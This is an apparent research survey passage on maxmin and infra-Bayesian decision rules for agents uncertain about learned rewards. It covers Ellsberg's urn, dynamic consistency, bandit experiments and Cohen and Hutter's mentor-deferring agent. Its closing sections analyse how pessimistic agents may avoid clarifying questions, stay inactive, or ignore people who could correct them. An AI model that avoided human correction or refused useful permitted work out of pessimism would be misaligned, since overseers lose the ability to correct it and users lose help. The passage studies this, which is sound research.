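E_π|r̂ − r*| ≤ (1/λ)( KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp(λ|r̂ − r*|)] ).

The last term depends only on errors under the reference policy, so Wang and colleagues treat it as constant and raise the budget in proportion to the divergence. This is sensible if errors increase with distance from the reference policy. Like the KL penalty, though, a budget set this way does not depend on the evidence behind the scores. It also makes the set depend on the policy, so the optimality theorem for a fixed set no longer applies exactly.

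Worst-case training can improve performance when the adversary chooses from a small set. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) let an adversary put more weight on the parts of a response with the highest training loss, within narrow limits fixed in advance. In one version, the adversary can raise the average loss by no more than about a third of a standard deviation. Compared with the same training without an adversary, the best versions gained 4.4 percentage points on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and 2.7 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, though one version lost 2.4 on another coding test. The adversary changed the weights on losses, not the rewards, so these results do not bear directly on doubt about the reward.

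A developer can also avoid choosing a sharp boundary. Halpern and Leung multiply each hypothesis's expected regret by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight can be the hypothesis's likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any hypothesis. If r₂ fits the comparisons worse than r₁ by 2 points of total loss, its weight is about 0.14. With S available, P's largest weighted regret is then 0.47 and Q's is 3, so the agent returns to P. The weighting limits the influence of implausible reward functions without excluding them, but it can't help with reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well. For those, the developer still has to decide how much error to allow.

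## Whether an ambiguity-averse agent can learn and stay consistent

An agent with a single probability distribution updates it by Bayes' rule, and the plan that looked best before the evidence arrived still looks best afterwards. But a maxmin agent can make a plan, learn something it knew it might learn, and then prefer a different plan.

### A plan that does not survive the news

Machina and Siniscalchi use Ellsberg's urn to show the problem. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The agent can take an even chance of a prize or play on. If it plays on, somebody draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent wins the prize. If not, the agent bets on red or black. With a win worth 1, the plans have the following values under the maxmin rule.

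| Plan | Winning colours | Lowest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Take the even chance | – | 1/2 |
| Play on, then bet on black | Black or yellow | 2/3 |
| Play on, then bet on red | Red or yellow | 1/3 |

The agent therefore plays on, intending to bet on black. Suppose it then learns that the ball is not yellow. The usual way to update an ambiguity set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. The probability of red is now 1/3 if all 60 unknown balls are black, and 1 if they are all yellow. A bet on red has at least a 1/3 chance of winning, while a bet on black may have no chance, so the agent switches to red.

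The odds of "black or yellow" were known because each fewer black ball meant one more yellow ball. The announcement rules out yellow, so yellow no longer offsets the uncertainty about black. It also makes the probability of red ambiguous, although the agent knew it exactly before.

An agent that foresees the switch will treat playing on as the red plan, worth 1/3, and take the even chance, although it could have had a plan worth 2/3. It would also prefer not to hear the announcement, because if it could bet on black in advance and not hear it, it would keep the guarantee of 2/3. That is 1/6 more than the even chance, so the agent would give up as much as a sixth of the prize to avoid hearing the announcement.

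### Asking a person which reward model is right

The same structure may arise when an agent can question the person it works for. Suppose surveys show that a third of users want formal answers. The other two thirds either want casual answers or don't mind, and nobody knows the split. Each group corresponds to one reward model, and an answer is worth 1 if it suits the user and 0 otherwise.

Without asking a question, the agent can answer casually and satisfy at least two thirds of users. Suppose it first asks, "Do you mind about the tone?" If the user says yes, the agent is like someone who has just heard that the ball is not yellow. It switches to a formal answer, and the share of users it is guaranteed to satisfy over the whole exchange falls to one third. A maxmin agent that anticipates this will not ask, even if asking carries no penalty.

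The agent would ask "Which tone do you want?", because the reply resolves the ambiguity and raises the guarantee to 1. It would give up to a third of a point to get the complete answer, and up to the same amount to avoid the partial one. Most answers are partial, since a few comparisons or a short remark seldom identify a single reward model.

### What rectangular sets cost

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, found when the conflict disappears for an agent that follows the maxmin rule at every stage and receives information in a fixed order. The agent's later preferences never overturn an earlier plan (dynamic consistency) if and only if its ambiguity set is rectangular and it updates every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if any allowed probability for the next piece of news can be combined with any allowed belief about what follows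 it.

The surveys' set fails this test. The share of users who care about tone and the share of those users who want formal answers each lie between 1/3 and 1, but their product must be 1/3. To make the set rectangular, the developer has to drop that constraint and allow every product from 1/9 to 1.

The enlarged set makes the agent consistent. A casual answer now guarantees nothing, since it is possible that every user wants formality, while a formal answer still guarantees 1/3. The agent therefore answers formally from the start and has no reason to avoid the question about tone. But the enlarged set discards the one fact the surveys established, and the agent loses a sound guarantee of 2/3. In the urn, the same enlargement makes the agent prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", which also removes Ellsberg's pattern.

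Consistency does not always require this much, because the trouble comes from news that resolves only part of the ambiguity. Machina and Siniscalchi give an example in which a coin toss decides which of Ellsberg's two choices the agent faces. A set of priors that treats the coin as fair and the urn as ambiguous is rectangular, and the agent makes both of Ellsberg's choices without changing its mind after the toss.

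A set can also be rectangular for one question and not for another. If the agent asks "Do you want a formal answer?", the original set does not need to be enlarged, because the probability of a yes is known. Consistency for every possible sequence of questions would require Savage's sure-thing principle throughout, which rules out Ellsberg's choices. This is awkward for an agent that can choose what to ask, because the developer cannot fix the order of information in advance.

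In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026) study preferences that are consistent over time and always favour a plan with higher total utility in every state. They prove that such an agent's aversion to ambiguity cannot change when every outcome improves by the same amount. If the agent also likes to hedge, its preferences must be variational, the family that contains the maxmin rule and the entropic value. This is a limitation when modelling people, who may well worry less about ambiguity when they are rich, but it is closer to a benefit for a learned reward. Reward models have no natural zero, so an agent whose caution depended on the level of its scores would be responding to an arbitrary result of training.

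### Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism

Some economists take these difficulties as a reason to reject ambiguity aversion altogether. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. They judge a choice rational if people would stand by it after seeing it analysed. An earlier version of the paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), considers the ways an agent might deal with the conflict and objects to each.

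An agent that does not foresee its change of mind can end up with a dominated result. It might pay a small fee to continue, intending to bet on black, and then switch to red, which it could have bet on without the fee. An agent that foresees the change avoids free information, as above. A theory restricted to rectangular cases does not cover ordinary situations such as learning that the ball is not yellow.

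The remaining option is to stick to the plan, but in their most striking example this makes the agent's choice depend on a sunk cost, which economics students are taught to avoid. Suppose a yellow ball wins only if the agent has paid a fee beforehand. If it does not pay, its best bet is red, which guarantees 1/3. If it pays, "black or yellow" guarantees 2/3 minus the fee. So it pays a fee of 0.3 and plans to bet on black, but refuses a fee of 0.4 and plans to bet on red. In both cases it then learns that the ball is not yellow. The remaining choice between red and black is the same whether or not it paid, yet it bets on black if it paid and on red if it did not.

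Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff designed update rules that make the agent stick to its plan. With a fee of 0.3, an agent following their approach discards every distribution in which fewer than a sixth of the balls are black, because those distributions would make it switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent then interprets the same evidence differently depending on what it stood to win in a case that it now knows did not happen.

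### Siniscalchi's reply

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts nearly all of these facts and disputes what follows from them. A theory of choice over time can have any two of these properties in full:

- freedom to represent any attitude to ambiguity,
- consequentialism, under which only the outcomes that are still possible affect a choice,
- dynamic consistency.

Expected utility keeps the last two and gives up the first. An ambiguity-averse agent has to compromise elsewhere, and Siniscalchi regards which compromise to make as a matter of modelling taste. But he agrees that an agent should not pick dominated options, and shares some of the unease about dropping consequentialism.

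Siniscalchi's best point is that an agent that refuses to hear about the yellow ball is choosing two things at once, whether to be informed and whether its later self can revise the bet. If the agent could commit to a plan, information would never hurt, because it could commit to ignoring it. Siniscalchi changes the example so that the announcement is useful. The agent now chooses between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins only on black. Without the announcement, the best it can guarantee is a 1/3 chance of winning. With the announcement and the power to commit, it can bet on black unless the ball is yellow, which guarantees 2/3. Without that power, it will choose the first bet after hearing "not yellow", which brings the guarantee back to 1/3.

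This defence works better for software than for people. A person who resolves to bet on black may not follow through, but a developer can train a policy on whole conversations, applying the maxmin rule to the entire plan, and then freeze it. The frozen policy carries out the plan because nothing in it reconsiders the objective. The conflict returns if the agent replans at each step during deployment. A committed agent also still violates consequentialism, so the sunk-cost example applies to it. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between the two camps, agreeing that existing theories fail to justify Ellsberg's choices but arguing that choices aimed at robustness may legitimately break the standard consistency conditions.

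### Soares and the Bayesian alternative

Perhaps an agent should keep a single distribution to avoid these problems. Nate Soares, writing as So8res, discussed this question in a 2014 series of LessWrong posts. He was answering a friend he calls Sir Percy, who refuses to assign exact probabilities and follows the maxmin rule.

Sir Percy is offered bets on a coin that may be weighted. He will say only that the probability of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. He can bet on heads, on tails, or on both, and each bet wins 60 cents or loses 50. At the worst probability for it, either bet alone loses 6 cents on average, so he rejects each one when it is offered alone. He accepts the pair, which pays 10 cents whichever way the coin lands. No single probability can produce these choices, because the expected values of the two bets always add up to 10 cents. A Bayesian who cares only about expected winnings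 will therefore want at least one of them.

Soares objects that the Bayesian will end up richer. Sir Percy, who is ambiguity-averse, replies that this holds only if someone can withdraw one of the bets, and that he does better in the worst case. But Soares points out that opportunities do come separately, and many pass before the matching one arrives. A language model mostly receives prompts one at a time. If it judges each uncertain response alone, it will turn down risks that would have cancelled out across users.

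The posts also consider three tennis matches, which Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin used to argue for the maxmin rule. In the first, the players are evenly matched. In the second, the bettor knows nothing about them. In the third, one player is far better, but the bettor does not know which. A Bayesian gives each player an even chance in all three, yet people prefer to bet on the evenly matched pair. Soares thinks much of this preference comes from loss aversion and suspicion. People dislike losses, including the prospect of sitting through a match they have already lost. They also have good reason to be suspicious, because a bookmaker who offers even odds on a lopsided match probably knows who will win. A Bayesian with the same suspicion refuses the same bet, and one that believes an opponent chose the mix of balls in Ellsberg's urn makes Ellsberg's choices too.

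Soares concludes that a rational agent could be averse to ambiguity, but that in people the aversion is a bias, and that probably no one should follow the maxmin rule. Al-Najjar and Weinstein similarly argue that people learn to be wary when others can manipulate the odds, and carry this habit into laboratory experiments where the odds can't be manipulated.

An agent is often right to be suspicious of a learned reward. A search for high scores tends to pick options that the reward model overrates (the optimiser's curse), so it works against the agent much as a well-informed bookmaker would. A Bayesian agent can correct for this by shrinking the scores, without a maxmin rule, but it can't correct for an error that none of its hypotheses describes.

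### Infra-Bayesian updating

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, starts from that gap. Its premise is that the real world is too complex to appear among an agent's hypotheses, partly because the world contains the agent. A hypothesis may therefore be a set of distributions, which specifies what the agent knows and leaves the rest open. The agent follows the maxmin rule over the set. The guarantee still depends on the truth being in the set, but a set can contain the truth even if no one can describe it exactly.

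Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the machinery in a finite form. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of which is negative. It gives a plan with reward f the value

λ E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent uses the lowest value that any member gives. When an observation arrives, the update treats each member as follows.

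1. Keep only the part of λμ that agrees with the observation, without scaling it back up.
2. Work out how much expected reward the plan would have earned in the branches that the observation has ruled out, and add it to b.
3. Rescale the whole set so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. This does not change the ranking of options.

With a single distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. The urn illustrates the case of several distributions, one for each possible share s of black balls from 0 to 2/3. The share of yellow balls is then 2/3 − s. A yellow ball would have won, so after the announcement that the ball is not yellow, the offset is 2/3 − s.

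| Share of black balls | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 | 2/3 + 0 = 2/3 |

The lowest value is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, as before the announcement, so the agent keeps to its plan. The offset preserves the hedge that ordinary updating destroyed. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid a free question about tone, since it can rely on itself to carry out whatever plan was best at the start.

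In Siniscalchi's terms, the infra-Bayesian agent gives up consequentialism. If yellow had paid nothing, every offset would be zero and the agent would bet on red, even though its evidence about the ball would be the same. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's sunk-cost objection therefore applies in full. In practice, the agent also has to track what it would have earned in every branch that did not happen, which is easy with three colours but hard after a long conversation.

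### Two bandit experiments

Aryal and colleagues built the first working reinforcement learning agent of this kind, for small problems in which only what the agent has learned carries over from one step to the next. The agent stores only the corner points of each set, which keeps the computation manageable.

In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machine arms, each paying 1 or 0. The probability of a payout was between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2, and an unknown, possibly adversarial mechanism could change these probabilities at every step. The maxmin policy always chooses arm 2, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. In the worst case, this policy earns an average of 0.3 less per pull than the better arm, while always choosing arm 1 could earn 0.5 less.

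The experiment shows less about the advantages of ambiguity aversion than the paper's title suggests. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one corner of the range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who spread its belief evenly would also choose arm 2. The ambiguity-averse agent also doesn't learn from success. It would still choose arm 2 even if arm 1 had paid out a thousand times in a row. This is right if an opponent may be letting arm 1 pay out to lure the agent into a later loss, but wasteful if the payout rates are fixed. No amount of evidence can narrow the set, because it is defined so that the past has no bearing on the next step.

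The other experiment did allow learning. The agent had to find out which of two arms paid out 70% of the time and which paid out 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a chance of losing 1,000, about 1% per pull judging from the reported losses. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but none for whether the world was risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the option with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected shortfall from the best policy over 100 pulls.

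| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The cautious agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a good prior. In the mostly safe setting, it did badly. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret there, so its median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm out of 100. The agent learned which arm gave higher rewards and used that knowledge to avoid it, because the better arm was the one that might be trapped. Since it then stopped pulling that arm, it gathered no further evidence that the arm was safe.

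### Deferring to a mentor

A pessimistic agent could get that evidence by watching someone else. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent takes its models of the world in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a threshold. It then plans for the worst model in that set. A higher threshold admits more models and makes the agent more pessimistic. When its worst-case value is low compared with what it expects a mentor to achieve, it lets the mentor choose the next action. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

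The risky slot machine shows how this helps. Suppose the agent has only two models, safe and risky, thinks them equally likely at first, and uses a threshold of 95%. It will not pull the better arm itself. But if the mentor pulls that arm and nothing terrible happens, each pull makes the risky model about 1% less likely relative to the safe one. After about 293 uneventful pulls, the safe model alone passes the threshold, so the agent drops the risky one and starts pulling the better arm. If the mentor also avoids that arm, the agent never learns whether it is safe.

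Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero. They also prove that a developer can make the agent pessimistic enough that it is arbitrarily unlikely to be the one to cause the first event of a given kind, without having to list the events to avoid.

The argument for the latter result resembles one that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later used against imitators. For any plausible model, there is a more pessimistic one that fits the past equally well but predicts no reward after the unprecedented event occurs. A large enough set of models includes this pessimistic one, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero.

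The assumptions are strong. The agent's models must include the true world, the mentor's true policy, and enough of those pessimistic variants. The mentor must be available whenever the agent defers. The agent also needs far more computing power than any real system has, so the result shows what pessimism plus deference could achieve in principle.

### Correction or inactivity

Cohen and Hutter added a rule that makes their agent defer, because pessimism alone discourages exploration. The following example shows whether a plain maxmin agent would ask for help without such a rule. The agent has two reward models and can act, do nothing, or give up 0.1 reward to ask a person whether to act and then follow the answer.

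| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The maxmin agent does nothing. Reducing the penalty for asking doesn't change this unless the penalty is zero, and then the agent is indifferent. Asking has its worst outcome under model 2, where the answer would only confirm that the agent should do nothing. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward would ask as long as it gave model 1 a probability between 10% and 90%. An agent that minimises its largest regret would also ask, since asking has a regret of 0.1 under both models and the alternatives can each have a regret of 1.

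Now add a second action, worth −1 under model 1 and 1 under model 2. Asking guarantees 0.9, because whichever model is right, the answer points to something worth doing. The maxmin agent asks. In general, a complete and reliable answer is worth

min over models of (the best reward available under that model) − (the best guarantee without asking).

This is 0 in the table, 1 with the extra action, and 1/3 in the example about tone. Pessimism leads an agent to seek correction only when, under every plausible model, some option is better than the safe fallback. If the fallback is already the best option under one plausible model, the agent settles for it, as does the robot that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined avoiding a pot of gold.

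The agent may also doubt the person it asks. Suppose there are two rival actions and the agent knows only that the person is right with probability at least q. Asking then guarantees 2q − 1.1, so the agent asks only if q is above 0.55. If its ambiguity set includes the possibility that people's answers are no better than chance, it goes back to doing nothing. A developer who extends pessimism from the reward model to human feedback may therefore produce an agent that ignores the people who could correct it.

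In pessimistic training methods for language models, the developer rather than the policy usually decides when to collect more judgments. This choice will matter more for agents that work alone for long periods and must decide when to stop and ask. A harsher penalty on uncertain rewards can't replace an explicit rule for when these agents should ask, or an objective, such as expected reward or regret, under which the answer has value.
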